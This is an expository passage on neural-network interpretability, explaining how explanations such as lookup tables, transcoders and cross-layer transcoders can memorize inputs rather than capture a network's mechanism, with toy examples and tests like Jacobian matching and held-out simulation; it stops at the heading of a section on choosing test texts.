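# Telling explanations that memorize inputs from explanations that capture mechanisms

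## What does it mean for an explanation to memorize inputs?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program does well on example data, and nobody writes down the rules that result. Researchers in the overlapping fields of interpretability and explainability try to recover those rules by producing explanations. An explanation is a simpler description of the network that people can use to answer questions about what the network does or would do. It may be a one-line rule, a diagram of a few working parts, a set of labelled internal signals or a paragraph of English. Researchers always build it from a finite set of inputs, usually a tiny fraction of those the network could receive, so an explanation may match the network on those inputs and fail on others.

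An input passes through the network in stages, called layers, and each part of the network produces a number or a vector of numbers, called its activation. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that researchers take to stand for one thing, such as "this number ends in 6". A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that researchers say carries out a particular behaviour. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, says its researchers locate features and link them into circuits, which reveal parts of the path from the input words to the output words. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from the activations, such as whether a film review is favourable. The mechanism is the sequence of steps by which the network turns an input into an output, including the intermediate results.

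*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats every kind of explanation as a surrogate model, which people use to answer questions about a network that is too complicated to reason about directly. A surrogate is useful only to the extent that it gives the same answers the network would.

### Memorizing networks and memorizing explanations

In machine learning, "memorization" usually means that a network stores particular training examples and reproduces them without using a general rule. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a line of research on forecasting memorization during training, early enough for developers to change the data before a model stores sensitive content.

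A memorizing explanation stores facts about the inputs used to develop it, so it matches the network on those inputs but fails on others. The network itself may not have memorized anything. Networks that memorize and networks that don't can each have either kind of explanation, as a network that takes two digits and outputs one digit can illustrate.

| | The explanation memorizes | The explanation captures the mechanism |
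|---|---|---|
| **The network memorizes its training data** | The network has stored arbitrary answers to 100 digit pairs. The explanation lists 60 of them and is blank on the rest. | The same network. The explanation states that each pair triggers a stored answer, and gives all 100 answers. |
| **The network follows a general rule** | The network adds. The explanation lists its answers to 60 pairs. | The network adds. The explanation states the rule and the steps. |

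In the upper right cell, a table can be the correct explanation if the network itself contains a table. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers and identifies features that work like entries in a lookup table. One of them activates when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and it promotes outputs that end in 5. An explanation with an entry for "6 and 9" is therefore right about this part of the model. The entry can apply to both 36 + 59 and 116 + 9, so it isn't a stored training example in the narrow sense.

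A network can also change how it produces its answers as it learns. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) cites suggestive evidence that some networks begin with memorized solutions and gradually replace them with algorithms that generalize. The explanation "it retrieves stored answers" could be true of such a network early in training and false later, even though its outputs on the training data are the same both times.

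### A network that adds two digits

Suppose a network adds two digits and outputs the last digit of their sum, so 7 and 8 give 5. An explainer sees the network's answers to 60 of the 100 ordered pairs of digits, picked at random, and has to say what the network does.

One candidate is a lookup table of the 60 answers the explainer saw. It is right on those 60 pairs but has no entries for the other 40, so its reader has to guess among ten digits and will be right on about 4 of them. The other candidate is the rule "add the digits and keep the last digit of the sum", which is right on all 100 pairs. Both candidates match all 60 known answers, so those answers give no reason to prefer the rule.

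Memorization by an explanation comes in degrees. An explainer may notice that the order of the digits never matters and use the table's entry for 7 and 8 for 8 and 7 as well. If the table covers a random 60 pairs, this raises the expected score on the unseen 40 from about 4 to about 24. The improved table still stores individual answers, but it also captures one true regularity of the network.

The rule gets a perfect score because this network follows it. An explanation has to match what the network does, including its errors, rather than what correct arithmetic would give. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that Quirke and Barez analyzed. It adds five-digit numbers but fails on rare sums such as 77778 + 22222, where a carried 1 must pass through four digits.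 "It adds" is a false description of the network on those sums, and an explainer who checked a modest random sample could easily miss the error.

An explanation that gets every output right may still describe the wrong mechanism. Suppose a network finds the last digit of 7 + 8. It could add the numbers to get 15, then drop the 1. It could also count up eight steps from 7, returning to 0 after 9: 8, 9, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The two procedures give the same answers for all 100 pairs of digits and differ only in their intermediate results. For example, only direct addition produces the number 15. Testing outputs alone therefore can't show which procedure the network uses, even if the test covers every possible input.

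Geiger and colleagues give a small example of the same situation. Four binary inputs form two pairs, and the output is 1 if both pairs match or neither does. A stepwise circuit checks each pair and then compares the two results. A one-shot circuit also checks the first pair, but it computes the output directly from the four inputs without using that check. Both circuits give the same output on all sixteen inputs, but reversing the result of the first check changes the output of only the stepwise circuit.

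Real networks can reach familiar answers by unfamiliar steps. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark examined three mid-sized language models and found that they represent numbers as points on a generalized helix, a kind of spiral. They propose that the models add by manipulating the helices for the two numbers, using what they call the "Clock" algorithm. Someone who knows only that these models add could predict most of their answers to sums without knowing how the models compute them.

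### Risk and overfitting

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* puts these cases into one formula. Write N(q) for the network's answer to a question q, e(q) for the answer that the explanation e gives, and D for a measure of the gap between the two. The risk of the explanation is its expected error:

L(e) = E[ D( N(q), e(q) ) ], with q drawn from a distribution μ.

This number is meaningful only once someone has chosen a distribution μ, a set of admissible explanations, and an error measure D. The distribution determines which questions count and how often each comes up. Possible questions include "What does the network output on 7 and 8?" and "What would it output on 7 and 8 if a researcher forced this activation to zero?" The admissible explanations may be tables, formulas of a certain kind, circuits, or probes. The error measure determines what counts as a mistake. It can equal 1 for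 a wrong digit and 0 for a right one, or it can compare the probabilities that the network and the explanation assign to every possible output.

These choices are implicit in common methods. When researchers score a linear probe by its accuracy, the questions involve observing the network without intervening on it, the admissible explanations are linear maps from activations to labels, and the error is misclassification. When they score a circuit for faithfulness, or how well it matches the network's own computation, they often disable everything outside the circuit and measure how much the output probabilities change. The formula allows bad choices. For example, if μ covers only the 60 pairs that the explainer saw, the lookup table counts as a perfect explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that a researcher can choose the three ingredients to make a favoured explanation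 win, and asks researchers to report their choices so that readers can notice.

Researchers can't observe the risk directly, so they compute the empirical risk, which is the average error on a finite number of questions put to the network. An explanation overfits when its empirical risk is low but its risk over all of μ is much higher. Suppose all 100 digit pairs are equally likely, and D is 1 for each wrong digit and 0 otherwise. The lookup table then has an empirical risk of 0 on the seen pairs, a risk of 0.36 over all pairs, and an error rate of 0.9 on the unseen pairs. For the rule, all three numbers are 0.

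How easily this happens depends on which explanations the explainer allows. If it allows any complete table, each of the 40 unseen pairs can take any of ten answers, so 10^40 different tables agree perfectly with the 60 known answers. Only one of them matches the network. If the explainer allows only rules of the form "the last digit of ra + sb + t", where a and b are the inputs and r, s and t are fixed digits, there are just 1,000 candidates, and the answers to three pairs (0 and 0, 1 and 0, 0 and 1) rule out all but one. But if the network outputs the larger of its two digits, none of the 1,000 rules fits it, and more data won't help. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this misspecification. With enough varied inputs, misspecification shows up as errors on the data the explainer used, whereas overfitting can't be detected from that data.

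Automated tools can unintentionally produce the equivalent of a lookup table. For example, a transcoder, which replaces a layer of the network with a few active features, may use its features to store individual data points. Geiger and colleagues raise the same concern about tools that learn where in a network a variable resides. The variable may be present only on the narrow set of inputs that researchers used to find it, and more powerful tools have more capacity to overfit.

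The remedy is to test the explanation on inputs that were not used to build it. A held-out input comes from the same source as the inputs used to build the explanation but was set aside, like any of the 40 unseen pairs. A distribution shift is a change in the kind of input, for example to three-digit numbers or to sums written in words.

Other questions are about what happens inside the network. An ablation removes or overwrites part of the network to see what changes. An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, gives part of the network the value it would have had on another input. One hypothesis is that the digit network counts. If so, its running total after four steps on 7 and 8 should be 1, with four steps to go, while on 3 and 5 it should be 7. To test this, we can run the network on 7 and 8 and replace the running total after four steps with the 7 from the run on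 3 and 5, leaving the number of remaining steps alone. A network that adds directly has no running total to replace, but one that counts will go on from 7 and output 1, which is wrong for both sums.

### Prediction, accommodation and what-if questions

People were suspicious of theories that fit only the known cases long before neural networks existed. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, gives the definitions now in common use. A hypothesis accommodates data if it fits them and its author designed it to fit them. It predicts data if it fits them without having been designed to. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute over the relative worth of prediction and accommodation to William Whewell and John Stuart Mill in the nineteenth century. Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts a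 surprising result cannot have done so by chance, and Mill answered that such successes impress only the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes later sided with Mill, holding that the evidence and the prior grounds for a hypothesis matter, but not when it was proposed.

A thought experiment by Patrick Maher shows why many philosophers have still sided with Whewell. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and adds that toss 100 will be heads. Another predicts all 100 results beforehand, ending in heads, and the first 99 come true. Both give the same sequence, supported by the same 99 tosses, yet the forecast for toss 100 seems far more credible from the person who predicted them all. Maher argues that luck would produce such a run with probability (1/2)^99, so the predictor very likely has a reliable method. The reciter has only the equivalent of a lookup table and one guess. Marc Lange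 changed the example so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. The predictor's advantage then almost vanishes, because anybody can see a pattern that connects the known tosses to the next one. The better diagnosis, for explanations of networks too, seems to be that known cases support a claim about new ones when something in the explanation connects them.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, trace the difference between prediction and accommodation to overfitting. They imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny Predictor builds her theory on the first part and accurately predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator builds hers on all of it. Real data contain noise, so a theory that fits them too closely has also fitted the noise. Penny's accurate predictions are evidence that she avoided overfitting, but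 Annie's close fit provides no such evidence. If an outsider can inspect both theories and score them for fit and simplicity, however, knowing how they were built adds no further evidence. The scoring draws on a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, who estimated a model's predictive accuracy as the log-probability that its best-fitting version gives the data, minus the number of adjustable parameters. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting.

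That conclusion also applies to networks, with one adjustment. A trained network's computation can be repeated exactly, so measurement error is seldom the problem, and chance differences in which inputs were sampled take the place of noise. The conclusion also implies that some explanations built to fit known data are sound. For example, a table of all 100 digit pairs is built to fit the data, and it predicts every output correctly because it includes every possible pair.

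Researchers can still predict something successfully without understanding it. Biderman and colleagues observe that a researcher could forecast a property of a model by fitting a curve to past training runs, without knowing what drives that property. The philosopher James Woodward holds that an explanation must let us answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions, by showing how the outcome would change if someone intervened on the things it depends on. On this view, a rough formula relating a plant's height to its water and fertilizer explains a little, because it gives approximately the right change in height for some changes in watering.

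Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, also construct a formula that explains nothing. Galileo's law relates the height h of a fall to its duration t by h = at². They add a term to it: h + (h − h₀)(h − h₁)…(h − hₙ) = at². The extra term is zero at the listed heights h₀ to hₙ, so the altered law is exactly right there, but it is wrong at every height in between. They compare it to a broken watch that tells the right time twice a day, and suggest that an explanatory relationship must hold throughout some neighbourhood of the actual values. The table of 60 digit pairs would rarely meet this condition. If the pair 7 and 8 is in the table, there is only about one chance in eight that all four pairs one step away, such as 7 and 9 or 6 and 8, are in it too.

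## How does an interpretability tool come to memorize inputs?

Researchers now do much of their work explaining networks with tools they train on data. The clearest examples of these tools memorizing inputs come from transcoders, which researchers use to trace circuits through language models.

### Modelling activations and modelling computation

Each layer of a transformer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which turns one vector of activations into another. The MLP consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the MLP's inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for units that are easier to interpret.

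A sparse autoencoder takes the activations at one point in the network and rewrites them as a combination of a few features out of many. A transcoder has almost the same design but reads the input of an MLP and predicts its output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it with two equations:

z(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec

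Here x is the MLP's input, z(x) lists the activations of the transcoder's features, and the b terms are constants. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of W_enc), which determines how strongly it activates, and a decoder vector (a column of W_dec), which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. Training minimizes

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z(x)‖₁,

which is the squared error of the prediction plus λ times the sum of the feature activations. The second term is the sparsity penalty. It pushes the transcoder to account for each input with few active features.

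This design makes circuits easier to trace. The direct effect of an early feature on a later one is the early feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. The dot product is the same for every input, so a researcher can calculate it from the weights alone. With autoencoder features on either side of an MLP, the researcher would have to trace the effect through all the neurons in between for each input. Transcoder features seem about as readable as autoencoder features. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features from each tool without knowing which tool they came from, and could interpret 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the autoencoder's.

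The transcoder's error term is called a "faithfulness loss", but it measures only whether the transcoder's output agrees with the MLP's. Olah (2025) argues in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, that researchers underestimated how much the move from autoencoders to transcoders changed. If an autoencoder's features are clear and add up to the activations, they correctly describe what the activations contain, whatever the network later does with them. A transcoder also implies something about how the network computes its output from its input, and it can have clear features and a low error while computing the output differently.

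A transcoder's computation can diverge only so far from the network's, because the transcoder replaces a single layer and must match the network again at the end of it. Similarly, two sorting algorithms whose memory had to agree after every step would probably be the same algorithm. Despite the extra risk, the transcoder was more accurate than the autoencoder when *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared them on a model with known features. The transcoder's output vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 to the true ones, against 0.465 for the autoencoder's, on a scale where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. The paper's explanation is that an autoencoder receives its target as its input, so it can rebuild the target from features that are geometrically convenient but have little to do with the mechanism, while a transcoder has to reproduce the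 transformation from the layer's input to its output.

### A transcoder that memorizes one point

Olah's note describes a network so simple that its mechanism is known for certain, and a transcoder that gets that mechanism wrong. Olah calls the work "very preliminary" and asks readers to treat it like early experiments a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

The network takes a vector x and returns the absolute value of each coordinate. Two ReLU neurons per coordinate do this exactly:

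yᵢ = |xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

In the training data, each coordinate is either 0 or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns, almost exactly, one feature for the positive side of each coordinate and one for the negative side.

Olah then makes one point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear over and over in the transcoder's training data. The network stays the same and has no special response to p. The transcoder nevertheless develops a feature that fires on p and outputs p, which Olah calls a datapoint feature. With convenient constants it is

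p · ReLU(p·x − 2),

where p·x is the sum of the first three coordinates of x. Its contribution to the output, on three inputs that differ only in the third coordinate, is as follows.

| First three coordinates of the input | p·x | Activation | Output of the datapoint feature | Output of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1 | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0.5) | 2.5 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1, 0.5) |
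| (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |

The feature's output is exactly right at p but wrong close by. On the second input, the transcoder's other features would have to supply the missing (0.5, 0.5, 0), and on the third they would have to supply everything. At p they must supply nothing, because if the ordinary features fired as usual, the total would be (2, 2, 2). In the transcoder that Olah trained, the ordinary features for the first three coordinates have rotated so that they no longer activate on p, which means that storing one input has also distorted the transcoder's account of the general rule.

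The transcoder learns the datapoint feature because of the sparsity penalty, since it could already reproduce p perfectly without it. The new feature lets p activate one feature instead of three (ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(x₃)). If p makes up 5% of the training data, as in one of Olah's runs, this reduces the average number of active features per input by 2 × 0.05 = 0.1. How much that reduction lowers the training loss depends on the size of the penalty, so the effect should grow with both repetition and sparsity pressure. Olah varied the two and found that their product controls whether datapoint features form.

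To detect a feature that memorizes a datapoint p, Olah takes the feature's output at p, measures its length in the direction of p, and subtracts the output's largest coordinate, counting negative results as 0. The datapoint feature scores √3 − 1, or about 0.73. The ordinary feature ReLU(x₁) scores 0, because its output at p is (1, 0, 0), whose length in the direction of p is about 0.58, less than its largest coordinate, 1. Olah calls the measure crude, and it works only for someone who already suspects a particular p.

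### Comparing slopes as well as outputs

The datapoint feature gives the right output at p by a different mechanism from the network's, and small changes to the input show this. If x₁ rises from 1 to 1.1, the network's first output rises by 0.1 and the other two don't change, but the datapoint feature raises all three outputs by 0.1.

The Jacobian of a layer is the matrix of all such slopes. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j. For the network at p, the first three rows and columns form the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, because each output depends only on its own input. For the datapoint feature, all nine entries are 1. Olah argues that the Jacobian is a natural place to look for a layer's mechanism. In a ReLU layer, it is a sum of contributions from the active neurons, each computed from that neuron's input and output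 weights, and it doesn't depend on arbitrary details such as the order of the neurons.

Jacobian matching adds a penalty to the transcoder's training, equal to the sum of the squared differences between the two matrices:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

At p, the datapoint feature has a penalty of 6, one for each of the six Jacobian entries that should be 0. Computing whole Jacobians for a language model would take an enormous amount of computation, so Olah estimates the penalty by nudging the input in a random direction v and comparing the two responses. For example, a nudge to x₁ alone changes the network's output along (1, 0, 0) and the feature's along (1, 1, 1), so the squared gap is 2. Nudges to x₂ and x₃ also give 2, and multiplying the average by the number of coordinates gives the full penalty of 6. In the absolute-value model, this penalty eliminated the datapoint feature, although the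 ordinary features for the first three coordinates stayed slightly rotated.

A transcoder can lower the new penalty without learning the network's mechanism. Olah found that it sometimes learns features with large weights and a very negative constant, which are barely active but have steep slopes. For example, the feature ReLU(50x₁ − 49.99) has an activation of only 0.01 at x₁ = 1 but a slope of 50. If the sparsity penalty sums activations, this feature adds a hundredth as much to that penalty as ReLU(x₁) does, but has fifty times as much influence on the Jacobian. A sparsity penalty that comes closer to counting active features prevents much of this, and Olah suggests that one could also penalize each feature's contribution to the Jacobian directly.

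A perfect match to the Jacobian may not even be desirable. Researchers believe that language models represent more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons that also serve other features, an arrangement called superposition. If one active feature is spread over ten neurons, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one strong direction of response, which belongs to the feature, and nine weak ones left over from the other things those neurons help represent. A transcoder that matched the Jacobian perfectly would also have to reproduce the nine weak directions, which are side effects that don't belong in an explanation.

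In real transcoders, the two Jacobians match poorly, and it is unclear how much of the mismatch is due to memorization. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, a preliminary update from Anthropic, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the Jacobians in an 18-layer language model and found that it tended to fall as transcoders got larger. They also doubt some of the lookup-table features that transcoders find for addition, such as the one for numbers ending in 6 and 9. They think the table is accurate in a sense but misses the geometric structure that language models seem to use for numbers, such as Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix. Some of the lookup table that researchers found in Claude 3.5 Haiku may therefore come from the tool rather than the model.

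Lindsey and colleagues propose replacing each MLP with matrices that each switch on for certain inputs and transform the whole activation vector. One matrix could in principle cover many sums that a transcoder would split into separate entries. The Jacobian of this replacement matched the network's substantially better than a transcoder's did at the same level of sparsity. Part of that advantage comes from the design, because the Jacobian of a transcoder with 50 active features can respond in at most 50 independent directions, while a single one of these matrices can respond in hundreds.

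Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined which features account for the match. In 13 publicly available transcoders, they found that many features are near copies of single neurons in the MLP. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google language model, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to the MLP's. The near copies alone scored about 0.3, while all the other features together scored about 0.05. The other features also depended heavily on the random starting point of training. When they trained two transcoders with a million features each from different starting points, only about 22,000 features in one had a close counterpart in the other, and nearly half of those were near copies of neurons.

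These results give reason to distrust many transcoder features, but they don't show that the features store inputs. The datapoint feature in Olah's model has a similarity of 0.58 to the true Jacobian over the three coordinates at p, higher than the real transcoder's 0.3. We therefore can't diagnose memorization from the score without knowing what else lowers it. Some of the unmatched features respond to recognizable things that no single neuron tracks cleanly, such as a particular two-word phrase. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they are unsure how far the network itself represents such things.

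### A lookup table that skips a step

An ordinary transcoder has to match the network after every layer. A cross-layer transcoder is less constrained, because a feature that reads the input of one layer can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Anthropic (2025) replaced a model's MLPs with cross-layer transcoders in its work on circuit tracing, partly to avoid listing the same feature again at every layer where it persists.

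Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, show that this freedom can hide a real step in the computation. They set the weights of a small network by hand so that it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

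If a and b differ, either e or f equals 1. Otherwise, both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron, i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which equals 1 only if a differs from b and c differs from d. For example, on the input (1, −1, 1, −1), e and g are 1, f and h are 0, and i = ReLU(2 − 1) = 1.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced the output of both layers perfectly, but it used only eight first-layer features and no second-layer features. Four of the eight each activate on one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and write the intermediate and final results at the same time. The other four activate when one of the XORs is false and cancel the corresponding intermediate results. Together, the eight features form a lookup table from inputs to answers. Ordinary transcoders, trained separately for each layer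 of the same network, also reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly, but their second-layer features read e, f, g and h as the real neuron does.

The outputs on the 16 inputs cannot reveal the difference, just as with the stepwise and one-shot circuits of Geiger and colleagues, but an intervention can. If a researcher sets e to 0 while the network processes (1, −1, 1, −1), the sum falls to 1 and i falls to 0. The cross-layer transcoder has no connection from e to i, so according to its circuit i should stay at 1. In an online discussion of the result, one reader replied that such a discrepancy matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new kinds of input.

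The skipped step follows from how training restricts active features. Some cross-layer transcoders limit the number of active features, so a feature that is already active can write to any number of later layers without counting again toward the limit. Others penalize each active feature in proportion to the length of its concatenated decoder vectors. Concatenating N vectors of length 1 gives a vector of length √N, so one feature that writes to nine layers has a penalty of 3, while nine features that each write to one layer have a total penalty of 9. As long as the outputs match, the training objective favours moving work into early features and leaving the later layers empty.

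Large models have no known mechanism to compare an explanation with, so the evidence from them is indirect. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Ordinary transcoders trained on the same data had roughly equal numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, circuits from a cross-layer transcoder attributed nearly all of the model's top prediction to features in the first two layers. In circuits from ordinary transcoders, the contributions built up steadily with depth. The two Gemma tools came from different developers, so other differences in their training may partly explain this result.

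Shabalin and Piotrowski add some preliminary support. In two cross-layer transcoders, one for Gemma 2 2B and one for Llama 3.2 1B, the more a feature writes to later layers, the less it tends to resemble any neuron in the MLP, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this to suggest that the cross-layer connections don't reflect the model's own computation.

The obvious fix is to penalize each decoder vector separately, so that using nine of them adds 9 to the penalty. Lange's group considered this the most promising fix but hadn't tested it when they first described the problem. A reader who had tried it on a Qwen 3 model reported little change in how active features were distributed over the layers. Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. That would prevent the longest shortcuts and reduce the compute needed for training, but a feature could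 still skip a step within its range.

### Ruling out tables in advance

Jacobian matching and separate penalties both change a transcoder's training objective. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) instead changes what is being explained, by splitting a network's weights into simple components that add up to the original weights. For each input, the method looks for a small set of these components that can produce the network's output.

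That requirement alone would still allow a lookup table. One could create a separate component for every training input, choose its weights so that it gives the right output on that input, and declare all the other components irrelevant there. A final component would supply whatever was needed to make the total correct. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that this "giant lookup table" would fit the training data perfectly and could be built without looking inside the network.

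One way to exclude a decomposition that memorizes inputs is to require that the components it treats as irrelevant to an input can be removed or left in, in any combination, without changing the output. For example, suppose a network with a single weight computes y = 2x, and a bad decomposition has one component of weight 2 for the input 1, another of weight 2 for the input 3, and a leftover component of −2. The three add up to the network's weight, 2. On the input 1, the first component alone gives the correct output, 2. But if the second component is left in as well, the total weight is 4 and the output is 4. The second component is therefore not irrelevant to the input 1, and the decomposition fails the requirement.

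A real network has too many combinations to check, so the method searches for the most damaging ones during training. Bushnaq's group applied it to a language model with 67 million parameters and four layers. About 10,000 components remained in use, and an average of 205 were needed at each position in the text. After 20 steps of searching for harmful combinations, the model's output distribution had moved by 0.83 on a standard measure of divergence, and after 320 steps it had moved by 40.2. Some combinations of components that the method counts as irrelevant can therefore still severely disrupt the output. The researchers don't know how much robustness is enough, but they argue against requiring complete robustness, because an extensive search can exploit random interference between parts that play almost no role in normal use.

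### When the network has stored the input

A datapoint feature, which represents a single input, is a mistake only if the network itself stores no corresponding entry. Language models do store specific items, most clearly when they recall facts. If a model has learned that Drew mentors Adam, no rule about names could produce that fact, and a table of such arbitrary pairs can't be replaced by anything shorter. Any complete explanation of how the model answers "Who mentors Adam?" has to include the pair.

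Explanations are harder to judge when the model may have memorized the text verbatim. Gemma 2 2B can continue the MIT licence, a standard software licence that appears in countless files, and after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" it predicts "sell". According to the cross-layer transcoder in Lange's study, the model recalls the phrase from the words before it. According to ordinary transcoders, the model combines features that promote forms of "sell" in this context with general features that continue a list of present-tense verbs with another such verb. When the researchers suppressed the general features, the model predicted "selling" instead. The same intervention had similar effects on a licence they had made up, which the model can't have memorized. The general features therefore seem to be real and the cross-layer explanation incomplete. Still, the researchers acknowledge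 that without knowing the true mechanism, they can't rule out that the cross-layer transcoder is right about the MIT licence and the ordinary ones show intermediate steps that the model doesn't use.

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, avoided this difficulty by choosing what the network would have to memorize. They trained small transformers on four-digit addition, with 40,000 training sums, and replaced a small share of the answers (5% in the main experiments) with ones in which every digit was wrong. A network can reproduce those answers only by memorizing them. By the end of training, the network gave nearly all of the wrong answers and was also almost perfect on new sums.

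The network kept doing addition even after it had memorized the false answers. Early in training, it gave the correct answers to the corrupted sums, though it had never seen those answers, and only later switched to the false ones. After the switch, when the researchers translated the activations of an intermediate layer directly into an output, they got the correct first digit for about half of the corrupted sums and the memorized digit for only about a tenth. One layer later, they got the memorized digit almost every time.

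The same thing happened with questions that need two facts, such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" When Du and colleagues removed the mentor's identity from the activations, the network became substantially worse at producing a memorized wrong answer, even though it could have stored that answer without working out who the mentor is. They also disabled the network's most important attention heads, which carry information from one word or digit to another. In most cases, this damaged memorization less than ordinary reasoning. If the network looked up each answer with a fixed key, losing part of the key should have destroyed the memory, so they conclude that the memories are spread over many inputs and intermediate results.

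The network's individual neurons suggest that it memorizes exceptions by adjusting the neurons it uses for addition, rather than by keeping several copies of a table, which could also explain the mild damage. One corrupted example was 3536 + 4028 = 6108, where the true sum is 7564. The neuron that mattered most for this answer normally responds to sums in certain ranges, including 7,000 to 9,000. After memorization it kept that general pattern, but its activation on this one sum fell from 2.07 to 0.18. A tool that represented the exception as a separate entry, "3536 + 4028 gives 6108", would correctly show that the network memorized the sum but would misrepresent how. These are small networks trained on artificial tasks, although Du's group cites earlier research by Huang and colleagues which found that language models' memory of verbatim text is also distributed and builds on their general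 language abilities.

An exception in a network's own behaviour is one sign that a table is in the network and not only in the tool. Du's network gives 6108 for one particular sum while getting almost all new sums right, so something in it must single that sum out. Olah's network follows the same rule at p as everywhere else, so nothing in it needs to refer to p. Behaviour is weaker evidence when a general rule would also give the stored answer, as with a correct sum that appeared in training or perhaps the word "sell" in the licence. Researchers then need to look inside the network. Du's group kept a copy of the addition network from before it memorized the false answers, and inserted that copy's neuron activations into the final network. The memorized answers largely disappeared while performance on new sums hardly changed. This shows that the memories are in the network and which neurons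 hold them.

Retraining the transcoder can test whether an entry for a memorized input reflects the network or only the sparsity penalty. If the network treats the input as an exception, a transcoder without an entry for it will get the output wrong, however many other features it uses. If the entry exists only because of the penalty, as in Olah's model, a transcoder without it can still be accurate by using a few more active features. Retraining with a weaker penalty, or with the duplicates removed from the transcoder's data, should therefore eliminate a spurious entry without raising the error at that input. Retraining from a new random starting point is less informative, since a heavily repeated input creates the same incentive every time.

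## Does the explanation predict inputs it was not built from?

Researchers test a description in words by checking whether someone who has only the description can predict the network's behavior on held-out inputs. They can't retrain it without a suspicious entry, as they can with a transcoder, because it has no entries to remove.

### Simulating a neuron from its description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated this test for GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. GPT-4 first read texts on which a neuron was most active, with the neuron's activation next to each token (a word or piece of a word), and wrote a short description such as "the word 'stop'". It then received the description and other texts, without the activations, and predicted the activation on every token. The score was the correlation between the real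 activations aᵢ and the simulated ones sᵢ:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² )

Here ā and s̄ are averages. A score of 1 means the simulated activations rise and fall exactly in step with the real ones, and unrelated predictions score about 0. If the real activations on the words "please don't stop now" are 0, 0, 10, 0 and the simulated ones are 0, 0, 5, 0, the score is still 1, because correlation ignores scale.

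OpenAI, where the group worked, released descriptions of all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, which corresponds to accounting for 64% of the variance in the activations. The vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI warned that even a high-scoring description could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it only describes a correlation.

Scores improved when GPT-4 thought up possible counterexamples and revised its description of a neuron after seeing how the neuron responded to them. If the description is "the word 'stop'", a sentence about a bus stop is a good counterexample to try. But once GPT-4 has used that sentence for a revision, it is no longer held out. Similarly, if a researcher generates ten descriptions and keeps the one with the best score, that description has been partly fitted to the scoring texts and needs a final test on fresh ones.

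A description may also fail because one phrase can't express how strongly a neuron responds to different things. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) therefore describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, and tests the sum by predicting activations on new inputs. A hypothetical neuron described as "3 × dog + 1 × grass" should respond three times as strongly to a dog as to a lawn. The description "dogs and grass" would not specify that ratio.

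### Which texts to test on

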